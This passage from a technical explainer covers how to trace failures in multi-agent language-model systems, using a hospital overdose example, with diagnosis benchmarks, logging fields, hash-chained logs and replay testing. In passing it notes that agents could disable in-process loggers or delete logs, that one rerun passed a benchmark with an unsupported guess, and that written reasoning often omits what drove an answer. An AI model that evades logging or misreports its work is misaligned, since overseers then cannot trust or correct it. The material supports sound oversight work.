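| 4, reviewer | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5, coordinator | 0 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

The program ranks step 2, the specialist agent's summary, first, which is correct under Wang's definition of a cause. But it has no information about kidneys and picks that step because so much of the run passes through it. It would pick the same step if the summary had been perfect and the pharmacist agent had made the mistake.

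### What the 94.9% measures

The position score $P$ has a weight of 0.70 but does not affect the ranking in the hospital example. $P$ is the average of four features. Two are the step's position and the same position counted in reverse, which always add up to the same total. The other two are distance from the error and depth, which also add up to the same total for every step if all the steps lie on a shortest route from the start of the run to the error.

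In Wang's tests, however, the program found the right step in 87.3% of scenarios using position features alone and in 34.5% using structure features alone, compared with 9.1% for random guessing. The published formula seems unlikely to reach 87.3% with position features alone, so the program may calculate the features differently.

The way Wang generated the scenarios may partly explain the high score. The generator put 60% of the bugs at steps 2–3, 30% at steps 4–6 and 10% later, which would help a ranking that favours early steps. This can't explain the whole score, because a program that always named the same step would be right at most 60% of the time, and AGENTTRACE also found 92.7% of the late bugs. Perhaps the generator also makes errors surface at a predictable distance from the bug.

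Wang replies that position matters beyond the benchmark because, in many deployed systems, early planning and routing decisions shape everything that follows, so early mistakes do the most damage. Real failures in SymFail give this some support, since most occurred within the first few recorded events. But in LongRCA Bench, half of the decisive errors fall within the last 48 steps of runs with a median length of 145. Wang's argument therefore holds for some systems but not others, and a hospital couldn't assume that weights from the constructed scenarios would suit its own system.

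### Why the scores don't contradict each other

A score of 94.9% on Wang's scenarios is compatible with about 50% on Who&When because Who&When is harder. Wang's scenarios have 8 to 15 actions and a single planted bug, and the method is told where the error surfaced. Who&When contains natural failures, often with several mistakes, and a method has to find where the error surfaced on its own. Its labels also depend on experts' judgement, whereas Wang knew the location of each bug because the generator had planted it.

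Similar methods score very differently on the two kinds of test. When Wang gave GPT-4 the whole log in one prompt, it found 68.5% of the planted bugs. GPT-4o, a later model, found 13.0% of the failing steps in Who&When's generated runs with the same basic approach.

Deng and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, because they used the same methods and the same model on both natural errors, from Who&When, and planted errors, from Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast*, the makers of Who&When Pro planted one error in each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 runs that failed as a result. DeFA's step accuracy was 52.7% on Who&When and 80.3% on 300 of the Who&When Pro runs. The all-at-once method scored 17.9% and 69.7%, respectively.

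AGENTTRACE's accuracy on Who&When could be anywhere between these extremes or below them. Wang leaves tests on production traces for future work. Until someone runs them, the 94.9% shows that the method can recover bugs from one generator, and it shouldn't be used to estimate the method's accuracy in a real hospital.

### What an engineer on call can do with the result

At current accuracy, an engineer should treat the step the software names as the first place to look. Suppose she needs 27 minutes to diagnose a run from scratch but only five to check whether a particular step is at fault. If the software is right 46% of the time, as CoLFA is, and she diagnoses the run from scratch whenever it's wrong, she needs about 20 minutes on average. With these times, the software saves work if it is right more than about 19% of the time. DeFA's accuracy on long Who&When runs is slightly lower, at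 17.2%, but diagnosing a long run from scratch would also take more than 27 minutes.

Accepting the software's diagnosis without checking it is much riskier, because a wrong diagnosis can lead to a useless repair while the system keeps producing wrong results. If the team asks the software again, it may repeat its mistake. Rerunning the case with the suspect step corrected is a stronger check than rereading it.

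A shortlist is more reliable than a single answer. In 83.2% of Who&When runs, DeFA's list of candidates before its final choice includes the step that the experts blamed. On the multi-agent runs in LongRCA Bench, CoLFA selects about half of the log, and that selection contains the right step 78.9% of the time. The same number of steps taken from the end of each run would contain it only 52.1% of the time. An engineer can therefore start with CoLFA's selection, but in about one run in five she'll also have to search the rest of the log.

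Software identifies the right agent more often than the right step, and knowing the agent may be enough to decide whom to call. If the software identifies the specialist agent as the source of the failure, the engineer can contact whoever maintains that agent's instructions and look through its steps first. Zheng and colleagues note that complete traces can substantially improve accuracy.

A team with many failures can look for patterns across them. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their simple methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in Magentic-One, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. The hospital could run the software on every reported bad order and see which agent it identifies most often.

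This works only if the software doesn't consistently make the same kind of mistake. In Wang's tests, GPT-4 got 173 scenarios wrong, and in 47% of those it identified the step where the error became visible as the cause. A model with the same bias would repeatedly identify the hospital's coordinator agent as the cause, even though that agent only filed the orders.

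## What a log must contain for a failure to be traced

Every diagnosis method in the previous section could use only what the log contained. Chen and colleagues measured how much this limit matters by hiding parts of the log and diagnosing the same failures again.

### Diagnosis with part of the record missing

Of the 220 failed runs in the TraceElephant collection, CaptainAgent produced 85, Magentic-One 91 and SWE-Agent 44. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, so tracing its failures means naming the faulty component, such as planning or tool use. Each trace has metadata: the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and a description of the system with its code.

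GPT-4o diagnosed the runs with the all-at-once method and with an *agentic* method, which let it read every step's output and open the inputs of any step. It had the correct answer to the task each time.

| Available record | Agent, all-at-once | Step, all-at-once | Agent, agentic | Step, agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
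| No inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Given full traces, the agentic method found the right step in about 66 of the 220 runs, compared with about 37 when it saw only outputs. The paper's headline figure of a 76% improvement is this difference as a share of the outputs-only score. Hiding the rest of the record cut step accuracy by 43% and agent accuracy by 18% from their full-trace levels.

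Hiding the inputs lowered accuracy slightly more than hiding the metadata, but the difference in the agentic method's step accuracy is only about nine runs and could be due to chance. When the inputs were already hidden, hiding the metadata too lowered accuracy by only two more points. The inputs and metadata probably overlap, since the task instruction, for example, usually appears in both. A team that can't keep everything should probably prioritize the inputs.

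The scores without inputs or metadata are close to GPT-4o's scores on Who&When, which also lacks the agents' inputs. The missing inputs may therefore explain much of the difference in scores between the two benchmarks. This comparison used only GPT-4o, so it's less clear how much newer models' scores would drop without this information.

A full trace also doesn't guarantee that the mistake can be found. The agentic method's step accuracy on full traces was 26% without the correct answer, which a hospital wouldn't have. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 52% when the mistake came in the last third of the run and 8% when it came in the first third.

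Chen and colleagues also reviewed the 184 failures in Who&When and judged that developers couldn't reliably diagnose at least 21% of them (about 39 runs) from outputs alone. They reran the original system for one of these failures, and recovering the missing inputs largely removed the ambiguity.

### One summary, three possible faults

At least three different faults could have kept the kidney result out of the specialist agent's summary.

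| Where the eGFR went missing | In the laboratory query's result? | In the specialist agent's input? | In its output? | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The database query | No | No | No | The query |
| The software that assembles the context | Yes | No | No | That software |
| The specialist agent | Yes | Yes | No | The agent's instructions |

An output-only trace contains only the fourth column, which is the same in every row.

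Another fault could make the wrong agent appear to be at fault. Suppose the specialist agent reported the eGFR, but the software shortened the summary and cut that result before passing it on. An output-only trace would show the eGFR in step 2 and a standard dose in step 3, so the pharmacist agent would appear to have ignored a result it never received.

### What each field is for

The table lists the fields a production log needs. The last column gives each field's status in the draft OpenTelemetry conventions, as they stood before the project moved them to a new repository. "Opt-in" means the software records the field only if the operator enables it.

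| Field | What a reader can find out | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Full input | What the agent had to work with | Opt-in |
| Output | What the agent wrote or decided | Opt-in |
| Tool arguments and results | What the agent asked for and what came back | Opt-in |
| Agent name and version | Which agent acted | If available |
| Parent step | Which earlier step led to this one | In the general trace format |
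| Model and settings | Which model answered, and with how much randomness | Mostly recommended |
| Instructions | What the agent's job was at the time | Opt-in |
| Permissions in force | Which actions the software would have let through | No field |
| Human approvals | Who approved the action, and on what information | No field |
| Start and end times | What happened first | In the general trace format |

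The *input* has to be the exact text that the software assembled and sent to the model. An engineer can't reliably rebuild it from earlier outputs, because the software may have selected, shortened or reordered them. Chen and colleagues note that a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent saw.

The *output* should include the reason the model stopped writing. OpenTelemetry has a field for this, with "stop" for a normal ending and "length" for a reply that reached its limit. If the specialist agent's summary ended with "length", the limit may have cut it off before the kidney result, and raising the limit could fix the problem.

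*Tool results* need particular care because agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on outside systems caused roughly half of the failures in TraceElephant. The log has to keep the result itself. From an entry such as "query succeeded, one record returned", a reader could not tell whether the record contained an eGFR.

*Agent names* need to be unique. If the hospital runs a specialist agent for each department and they all appear in the log as "SpecialistAgent", an engineer can't tell which agent's instructions to change.

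The log must record the *parent step* because agents may work in parallel. Two subagents might finish within a second of each other, and the pharmacist agent might use only one of their reports. Wang's AGENTTRACE follows links backwards from an error, so the log must let it match each sent message with its receipt and each piece of data with the steps that used it.

OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. In its example, a request for "gpt-4" is answered by "gpt-4-0613". If bad orders started on a Tuesday and the answering model changed on the Monday, that change is an obvious possible cause. A change in the agent's instructions would be equally plausible, so each step needs the text of its instructions or a version number that leads to it. Replaying the run would require more records, such as stored tool results.

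The log must record the permissions each agent had when it acted, since administrators change them. If a coordinator agent filed an order without approval, someone reading the log needs to know whether the agent got around a block or nobody had set one up.

A record of a *human approval* should show what the person saw as well as the decision. Suppose a pharmacist had approved the overdose after reading only the specialist agent's summary. She would have had no better chance of catching the error than the reviewer agent did, but a log entry with only the words "approved by pharmacist" would make her look responsible.

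Timestamps can show why something is missing. If the specialist agent wrote its summary at 10:01 and the laboratory released the eGFR at 10:02, the summary lacks the eGFR because the system ran too early. But clocks on different machines can differ, so the log must also record the links between steps.

### What existing loggers leave out

Wang and colleagues compare published logging methods on ten criteria. Three concern where a method records activity: across the whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, and in communication between agents. Five concern what it records: the agents' identities and changing states, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern whether it runs inside the agents' software or intercepts traffic at the software's boundaries.

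These logs commonly record inputs, results, measurements and context, but fewer record reasoning and permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that a logger can observe a model call directly, whereas somebody has to attach a permission to the action it governed. For communication between agents, the weak point mentioned earlier, the log must record what each agent did and show that the two records belong to the same exchange.

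A typical logger in this survey would therefore probably record the specialist agent's summary and the pharmacist agent's dose, but its log might not show whether the summary reached the pharmacist agent unchanged.

None of the ten criteria specifically covers human approvals. The survey also concentrates on research papers and excludes industrial documentation with too little technical detail, so its findings may not describe commercial products well.

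### Capturing the record

Developers can place the recording code inside the agents' software, as AlSayyad, Huang and Pal (2026) describe in *AgentTrace: A Structured Logging Framework for Agent System Observability*. Their program writes logs and is different from Wang's AGENTTRACE, which searches existing logs for the cause of a failure.

AlSayyad and colleagues' program replaces an agent's functions with wrappers. When the agent calls a function, the wrapper:

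1. records the start, the function's name and a summary of its arguments;
2. runs the original function;
3. logs any marked reasoning in the result as a separate entry;
4. records the duration and a summary of the result, or the error if there was one.

The wrapper gives each call its own identifier, plus one shared by all calls in the run. The program also uses OpenTelemetry to record traffic with databases, web services and other outside systems.

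Wang and colleagues write in their survey that this program records arguments and return values, but its published algorithm stores only summaries of them. A summary may be enough to find a slow function, but it could easily omit a value such as an eGFR. AlSayyad and colleagues say that their logs can be used to attribute failures reliably with little overhead, but they report no experiment testing either claim.

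The alternative is to intercept traffic between components. Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant with a *proxy*, a program that sits between the agents and the language model. The proxy saves each request from the agents, forwards it to the model, saves the reply and passes it back. This requires no changes to the agents' own code, and the log contains exactly what the model received.

The proxy has less information about the system sending the requests, so Chen and colleagues had to extract agents' names by searching for patterns such as "Planner:" at the start of a message. That would work badly in a system whose agents don't label their messages.

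According to Wang and colleagues' survey, a logger called AgentSight observes model traffic and the operating system from outside the application, and another method records requests at a gateway between the agents and their tools.

The hospital would need records from more than one place. A proxy in front of the model would show that the specialist agent's input lacked the eGFR, but not why. If a gateway in front of the laboratory database showed that the database had returned the value, the engineer would know that the software between the gateway and the proxy had lost it. Wang and colleagues found that only a few loggers combine internal and external recording.

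### Joining the records of several agents

OpenTelemetry calls the record of one operation a *span*. A span has its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and a trace identifier that it shares with the rest of the run. When one agent calls another, the software has to send the trace identifier and the calling span's identifier with the message, so that the second agent's spans join the same trace.

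The link breaks if anyone drops the identifiers. If another company supplied the hospital's reviewer agent and its software started a new trace, an engineer would have to match the two records by time and content. A shared conversation identifier can help when a conversation covers several traces. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, requires every span to have a conversation identifier and an agent name, which should be unique.

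OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give these fields common names, but the conventions aren't finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Boyu Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, still labelled them "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. Under the project's transition rules, older recording tools should keep using the earlier version by default, so two agents in one system may record the same field under different names.

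Even when suppliers use the same field name, they may mean different things by it. One might use "output" for only the agent's final answer, while another includes its reasoning. Wang and colleagues make the same general point about converting logs to a common format. A team that converts its logs should keep the originals in case the conversion loses something.

A more immediate problem is that logs may omit the text of model calls by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that recording tools should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because the text is often sensitive and large. Greptime (2026) shows that a developer can start recording calls to OpenAI's models with one line of code but must enable recording of the text separately.

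A hospital that kept the default logging settings would have less information than a trace of only the agents' outputs. Its log could show five completed operations with agent names, models, token counts and times, but not the patient summary or the dose.

Besides the default, OpenTelemetry describes two ways to keep the text. An operator can store it directly on the spans, which suits testing before deployment. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive content, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the spans.

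### Volume and sampling

Full inputs take up much more space than outputs because an agent's input often includes the conversation so far. Suppose that each of $n$ steps produces $m$ tokens and that every agent receives all the earlier outputs. The inputs then contain

$$m\,(0+1+\dots+(n-1))=\frac{m\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. In a 50-step run with 1,000 tokens per step, the outputs come to 50,000 tokens and the inputs to 1,225,000, about 25 times as many. At four bytes per token and 2,000 runs a day, the outputs need 0.4 gigabytes a day and the inputs 9.8.

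Most of the text in a full log of every step's input is repetition, so the logger can store each message once and record, for every step, which messages the input contained and in what order. It must also record any changes the software made to those messages, or the input rebuilt from the log will be wrong. To check the rebuilt input, the logger can save a *hash* of the original, a short code computed from the text that will almost certainly differ if even one character changes.

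Shortening the text is riskier. OpenTelemetry permits recording tools to truncate messages. If the logger cut the eGFR from the end of the specialist agent's input, a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent never received it. The log should mark every place where text was cut.

More text can also make automated diagnosis harder. On TraceElephant, the step-by-step method found the right step in 16.7% of runs and the all-at-once method in 28.1%, although step-by-step had done better on Who&When. Chen and colleagues suspect that the longer inputs overwhelmed the model. The agentic method partly avoids this problem by opening only the inputs it needs.

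Operators can also save space by *sampling*, or keeping only some runs. If a hospital with 20 wrong cases a day kept a random 10% of runs, it would have about two bad traces a day, perhaps enough to find the cause of a recurring fault. But it couldn't use the logs to find the other 90% of affected patients, and there would be only a one-in-ten chance that it had kept the run the nurse reported.

Some operators sample after runs have ended and keep only those that produced errors. This method would discard the hospital run, which finished normally. Deciding at the start of a run is no better, because the fields that OpenTelemetry lists for an early decision, such as the type of operation and the name of the model, contain no information about the patient's kidneys.

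Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, a recording tool that can upload text separately should offer every operation's text for upload, even if sampling discards the span. A hospital could therefore sample the spans it uses to monitor speed and cost, and keep the text and identifiers of every run in its own store.

### Sensitive data and redaction

Inputs that explain a medical failure will usually contain medical data, and data-protection law may restrict who can read them. Removing that data can remove the evidence needed to trace the failure. If software replaces every laboratory value with "[REDACTED]", a reader can see that a specialist agent received a result but not that the result was dangerously low. If the software deletes the values without leaving a mark, the agent appears to have received no values.

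Chen and colleagues had an easier task because they ran their agents on public benchmark questions. They still filtered out file paths and possible personal identifiers and inspected each released trace by hand. They suggest redacting or hashing sensitive text where necessary.

Hashing preserves some of the evidence. If the same hash replaces the eGFR wherever it appears, an engineer can see that the value was in one agent's input and missing from its output. Methods such as CoLFA, which search for numbers that recur across steps, could still follow the value. But eGFR results are usually whole numbers below about 150, so anyone could hash every possible value and look for a match. The software would have to include a secret key in the hash calculation to prevent this.

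Hashing also hides values that clinicians need. A pharmacist reading the trace needs to know that the result was 24, because she can't tell from a hash whether the dose was dangerous. The hospital could let engineers search a redacted trace and give a smaller group access to the original text. According to OpenTelemetry, external storage makes such separate access controls possible.

### Protecting the log from changes

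A log is weak evidence if the people or agents under investigation could have edited it. *Append-only* storage reduces this risk because it allows new records but no changes to old ones. AlSayyad and colleagues' program only appends to its log files, but their paper describes no protection against another program rewriting them.

Linking the records in a *hash chain* makes such edits visible. Let $r_n$ be the $n$th record, $H$ a hash function and $\Vert$ the joining of two pieces of data. Each record's hash also covers the previous hash:

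$$h_n = H(h_{n-1} \,\Vert\, r_n)$$

Suppose somebody changes the reviewer agent's "approve" to "reject" in record 4. The record no longer matches its stored hash, and correcting that hash would mean recalculating the hash of every later record. A person who controls the whole log could do this. The hospital can guard against it by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside auditor, who could then show that the earlier records had changed.

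A hash chain can't reveal that the software wrote a false record or failed to record an event, so the log's reliability also depends on where the recorder runs. AlSayyad and colleagues' wrappers run inside the agents' own program, so an agent that can execute code there might be able to disable them. An agent could also delete log files without intending a cover-up, for example because it was told to free disk space and the files are large.

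A proxy on a separate machine is harder to interfere with, as long as the agents can't access that machine. The network must also block every other route to the model and the tools, or an agent could act without leaving a record.

The operator must also decide what happens when logging fails. AlSayyad and colleagues designed their program so that logging failures never stop the agent. That is sensible for a travel planner, but a hospital might prefer that the coordinator agent file no orders while the log is down, even though a fault in the logging system would then delay treatment. Numbering the records in advance would at least make most gaps visible.

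### What written reasoning can prove

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. AlSayyad and colleagues want their records to be faithful to the agent's internal behaviour, and their program saves this text when the model's provider makes it available. However, even an exact copy of the text may not be a true account of why the model acted.

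Suppose the specialist agent's reasoning reads "eGFR is 24, but the summary should be brief." This is strong evidence that the agent received and registered the result. It also suggests that developers should look at any instruction to be brief, though it doesn't prove that the agent omitted the result for brevity.

An investigator can conclude even less if the reasoning never mentions the kidneys. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%, so the written reasoning usually left out something that had affected the answer. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates may be different for current models.

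An agent can also write down sound reasoning and then act against it, which was one of the more common failures in the MAST study. Even a correct chain of thought therefore may not explain the answer that follows it.

Written reasoning is probably more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. If the pharmacist agent misplaces a decimal point in the third line of a dose calculation and the same error appears in the order, the text is good evidence of where the calculation went wrong. A model can omit a fact from a summary without working through any steps in writing, so the cause of the omission may never appear in the text.

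The log should keep each agent's reasoning separate from its answer because other agents may never see the reasoning. AlSayyad and colleagues' program removes text marked as reasoning before returning the answer. If the specialist agent mentioned the eGFR only in its reasoning, the value could appear in its log entry without reaching the pharmacist agent. A reader who overlooked this might blame the pharmacist agent for ignoring the value.

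Some tools supply reasoning that the agent never wrote. Watson, included in Wang and colleagues' survey, infers possible reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs. This can give an engineer ideas about what caused a failure, but the log should label it as inferred so that nobody later quotes it as the agent's own words.

Chen and colleagues argue that output-only traces mainly lack the context of each decision, not more reasoning text. But even the specialist agent's full input wouldn't show whether an instruction to be brief caused the omission. To find out, the hospital would have to remove the instruction and rerun the step enough times to rule out chance.

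## Replaying a failed run to test a diagnosis and a repair

If the hospital's developers delete the instruction to be brief and the next run produces a correct order, they can't tell whether the deletion worked or the model just happened to write a different summary.

Luan and colleagues measured how often results change without any repair. They took 54 successful runs of web tasks and repeated each one three times with the same settings. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once.

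A rerun can also produce an answer that passes the benchmark while the fault remains. One task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago from 2014 to 2023, but the pages the agents retrieved didn't contain the weather data. On a rerun, the system answered 30%, with a note that this relied on general historical patterns. The answer passed, although the agents still hadn't found the data.

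### Why runs differ even at temperature 0

A language model gives each possible next token a score $z_i$. The surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*. In an example from *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), four tokens have scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1 and −1. The top token has a 64% chance of being chosen at a temperature of 1 and 87% at 0.5. At a temperature of 0, the software normally skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the same input should always give the same output.

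In practice, replaying the same request often doesn't produce the same text, because computers round numbers as they add them. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The token scores for the hospital's request may therefore depend very slightly on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text then follows from that choice. A few different tokens can lead an agent to escalate a case to a person instead of looking up an order.

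Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a version of SGLang, a program for running language models, in which results don't depend on the batch. It reports an average slowdown of 34.35%. The company Thinking Machines Lab had reported 61.5% for its own version. A hospital that runs its own model could accept that delay when replaying a failed run, but one that uses an outside provider usually has no control over batching.

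Developers would have to test a repair on more than one case even if the model's outputs were perfectly repeatable. Any change to the instructions gives the model a different input, and even a harmless rewording could change the output when two options are almost equally likely. One successful replay therefore wouldn't show that the repair works.

### How SymTrace replays a run

Luan and colleagues built SymTrace to keep everything before a suspected step as it was. During an ordinary run, the program:

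1. saves every request to a model or tool, along with the reply;
2. builds a graph showing which events depended on which;
3. saves the order in which the events happened, because the graph may allow several orders;
4. stores all this with the task, the starting state and the settings.

To test a change at a chosen step, it then:

1. restarts the system with the same task, starting state and settings;
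2. compares the position and content of each new request with the record;
3. returns the recorded reply if they match, and stops the replay if they don't;
4. adds the change to the request at the chosen step and sends it to the live model;
5. lets all later steps run live.

The agents' code runs normally throughout and rebuilds its internal state from the recorded replies, so SymTrace doesn't have to save that state separately.

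Replay would be especially useful for testing the hospital's reviewer agent. If the specialist agent omits the kidney result one time in five, the developers would need about 100 full reruns to show the reviewer agent 20 incomplete summaries. With replay, they can feed back steps 1 to 3 and present the same incomplete summary 20 times with the old instructions and 20 times with the new ones. If the reviewer agent approves all 20 overdoses with the old instructions and rejects all 20 with the new ones, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. With the new instructions, it could still miss up to about 14% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

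Replay is less helpful for the specialist agent because the output of its own step varies between runs. If the developers replay step 2 unchanged, the summary will include the kidney result four times out of five.

### How often the same failure returns

Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on the 536 failed runs in SymFail, their human-labelled collection. They kept the model's temperature at 0 and ran each failed task three times from the beginning and three times with replay up to the labelled failure point. Neither test included a repair.

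| Method | Same failure, share of all executions | Same failure in all three executions |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | 67.97% | 41.42% |
| Replay | 80.78% | 52.43% |

Every reused step matched its record exactly, so the remaining variation came from the live steps or from errors in judging them. In one case, Wikipedia answered the original request but rejected the replayed one with a "too many requests" error. In another, three runs with identical histories produced three different unsupported answers.

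A language model judged whether each failure was the same as the original. The researchers checked 72 of its judgements and confirmed five errors. In each, the model had missed a genuine reproduction of the original failure, so both rates in the table may be slightly too low.

Replay helped more when it could reuse more of the run. It raised the reproduction rate by 9.8 percentage points when it reused two or three recorded events, and by 25.7 points when it reused at least nine. This is encouraging for long production runs, although a late failure point may also leave fewer remaining events that could change the outcome.

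If nearly a fifth of failures don't recur in the same form from an identical history, one successful replay is weak evidence for a repair. Developers also need to replay the unchanged step.

### What one targeted change repaired

For the repair experiment, Luan and colleagues used software to choose the step to change. Fixed rules flagged steps with visible symptoms, such as repeating an earlier action or carrying on after an error, and a language model confirmed or rejected each flag. At the first step with a high enough score, SymTrace gave the agent a description of the symptoms with quoted evidence and prompted it to revise its decision. The software didn't have the correct answer to the task.

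| Method | Attempts per failure | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Up to 3 | 37 (6.90%) |
| Full rerun after reflecting on the failed answer | Up to 3 | 23 (4.29%) |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | Up to 3 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Replay with a general request to recheck the last step | 1 | 7 (1.31%) |
| Replay with the same request at a random step | 1 | 20 (3.73%) |
| Replay with specific evidence at a suspicious step | 1 | 108 (20.15%) |

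The two replay methods with general requests serve as controls and show that restarting partway through a run does little by itself. But the successful method both chose the step more carefully and gave more specific advice, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The paper's counts cast doubt on its comparison with full reruns. Three attempts at each unrepaired failure and at least one at each repaired failure make at least 1,534 attempts. Each attempt should need at least one API call (a request to an outside service such as the model), but the paper reports only 1,021 calls. Either the count is incomplete, or many reruns stopped before reaching the model, which would make full reruns look less effective than they are.

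The targeted change didn't repair 428 of the failures, or about four fifths. In some of these, the software may have chosen the wrong step, or its advice may not have told the agent what to do instead. Many tasks may have been too hard for these systems, which succeeded in only 64 of their 600 original runs. A hospital system that gets 99% of its orders right might be easier to repair, but this experiment can't show that.

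A failed repair therefore doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. Because the benchmarks scored only the outcome of the task, not whether the original fault was gone, a successful repair doesn't fully confirm the diagnosis either. Some of the 108 repairs could resemble the Chicago answer.

Each of these changes also repairs only one run. To fix the system, the hospital would have to turn a successful change into a permanent instruction or a code change, then test it on other patients' cases. Those tests should include orders that were already correct, since Luan and colleagues tried their targeted changes only on failed runs.

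### When a change neither works nor refutes the diagnosis

DoVer, the method by Ma and colleagues that edits a suspect message or plan, also checks whether the agents carried out the edit. It works in four stages:

1. A language model divides the failed run into *trials*, each starting with a new plan.
2. It names a suspect agent and step in each trial, with a reason.
3. It writes a new plan or a clearer instruction from the orchestrator to another agent.
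4. The software restores the saved state before that point, applies the edit and runs the rest of the task three times.

The diagnosis counts as supported if at least two of the three runs succeed. If the agents carry out the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress, the diagnosis counts as refuted. If they carry out the edit and get measurably closer to the answer, the diagnosis counts as partly supported. All other results are inconclusive.

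Ma and colleagues tried this on Magentic-One, with agents that ran on GPT-4o. They used the tasks from Who&When's hand-crafted runs, which come from the GAIA and AssistantBench benchmarks, and easier GAIA tasks.

| Tasks | Trials edited | Success rate after the edit | Supported | Partly supported | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
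| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |

On maths problems with a different system, AG2, the success rate after an edit was 49.0%.

In one refuted case, DoVer attributed the failure to the web-browsing agent not finding a data file, though the agent had already opened it. DoVer instructed the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again.

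In one inconclusive case, which involved a link at the bottom of an article, DoVer instructed the browsing agent to jump straight to the end of the page, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. Ma and colleagues later added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved how the agent read PDF files. With these changes, DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive. Rewording the orchestrator's message could not have supplied the missing tool, so some of the four fifths that Luan and colleagues left unrepaired may also need new code.

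Testing by intervention avoids some of the problems with human labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. But they found that different edits could each make the same failed run succeed, as in the hospital case, so a successful edit doesn't identify a unique cause.

DoVer's success rates also need a comparison with unchanged replays. Ma and colleagues compared DoVer with two methods that use feedback on the final answer, neither of which rescued any of 26 failed GAIA runs. That comparison doesn't show how many runs would have succeeded if the system had continued from the same point without an edit.

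### Replaying less of the run

Chen and colleagues used replay to improve a diagnosis rather than to repair a task. Their method proposes up to three suspect steps in a TraceElephant run, along with what each step should have produced. It then edits the input of a suspect step, reruns that step and checks whether the agents behave as expected over the next three steps.

This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% when the method had the correct answer to the task, a gain of about seven runs out of 220. Without the answer, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 27.6%. Such small gains could partly be chance. The method also relies on a language model's guess about what the suspect step should have produced, so a bad guess could make the check's result wrong.

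Chen and colleagues stop the replay after three steps, partly because randomness in later steps can hide a local improvement. The method can therefore show that an edit improved the agents' next few decisions, but not that it would have prevented the failure. Seeing the pharmacist agent calculate a lower dose may give the hospital enough evidence to support a diagnosis, but not to approve the repair.

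The time needed to search a whole run by replay grows quickly. Testing three possible changes at each of 50 steps, with ten replays per change, would require 1,500 replays, or 25 hours at one minute each.

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, tried to predict the results of replays instead. They removed events from recorded runs, replayed what followed and measured how much the outcome and later behaviour changed. They then trained a small program to rank events by this effect, using 13 features such as an event's position in the message graph and signs of uncertainty. The trained program ranks events without replays or calls to a language model.

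They score it by *Recall@5*, which measures the share of the most influential events that appear in its top five. On kinds of trace it hadn't seen in training, it scored 0.93, compared with 0.73 for an earlier version that added up weighted features. Choosing five events at random scored 0.45, so the task is easier than finding one faulty step in a long log.

An influential event also needn't be a mistake. Removing the hospital's correct triage message could change everything that follows, so the program might rank it highly. The program can help a developer choose which steps to replay under a fixed budget, which is how Cha and colleagues describe its purpose, but the developer still has to read those steps and test a correction. Training the program also required replays.

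### An order that must not go out twice

Suppose the developers replay the hospital run with new instructions at step 2. Steps 3 to 5 then run live, and step 5 files an order. If the coordinator agent still has access to the real ordering system, the test could order the drug for the patient a second time. The developers must connect the agent to an isolated copy of the ordering system that can't reach the pharmacy, and block any other action with outside effects, such as paging a doctor.

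Recorded replies can cause the opposite problem. Suppose developers want to test a change to a sixth agent, which checks the status of filed orders. Replay returns the recorded message that the order went through, but it doesn't create an order in the test copy. The sixth agent looks for the order, finds nothing and reports a fault that the original run didn't have. Luan and colleagues note this limit and say developers must restore the missing object or safely repeat the action that created it.

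The patient's records have also changed. By the time the nurse reports the overdose, the eGFR might be 19 instead of 24, and the chart will list two days of the drug. If the repaired pharmacist agent looks up the kidney result in the live database, it will get today's value. The agent might then propose a dose that suits the patient now but would have been wrong on admission.

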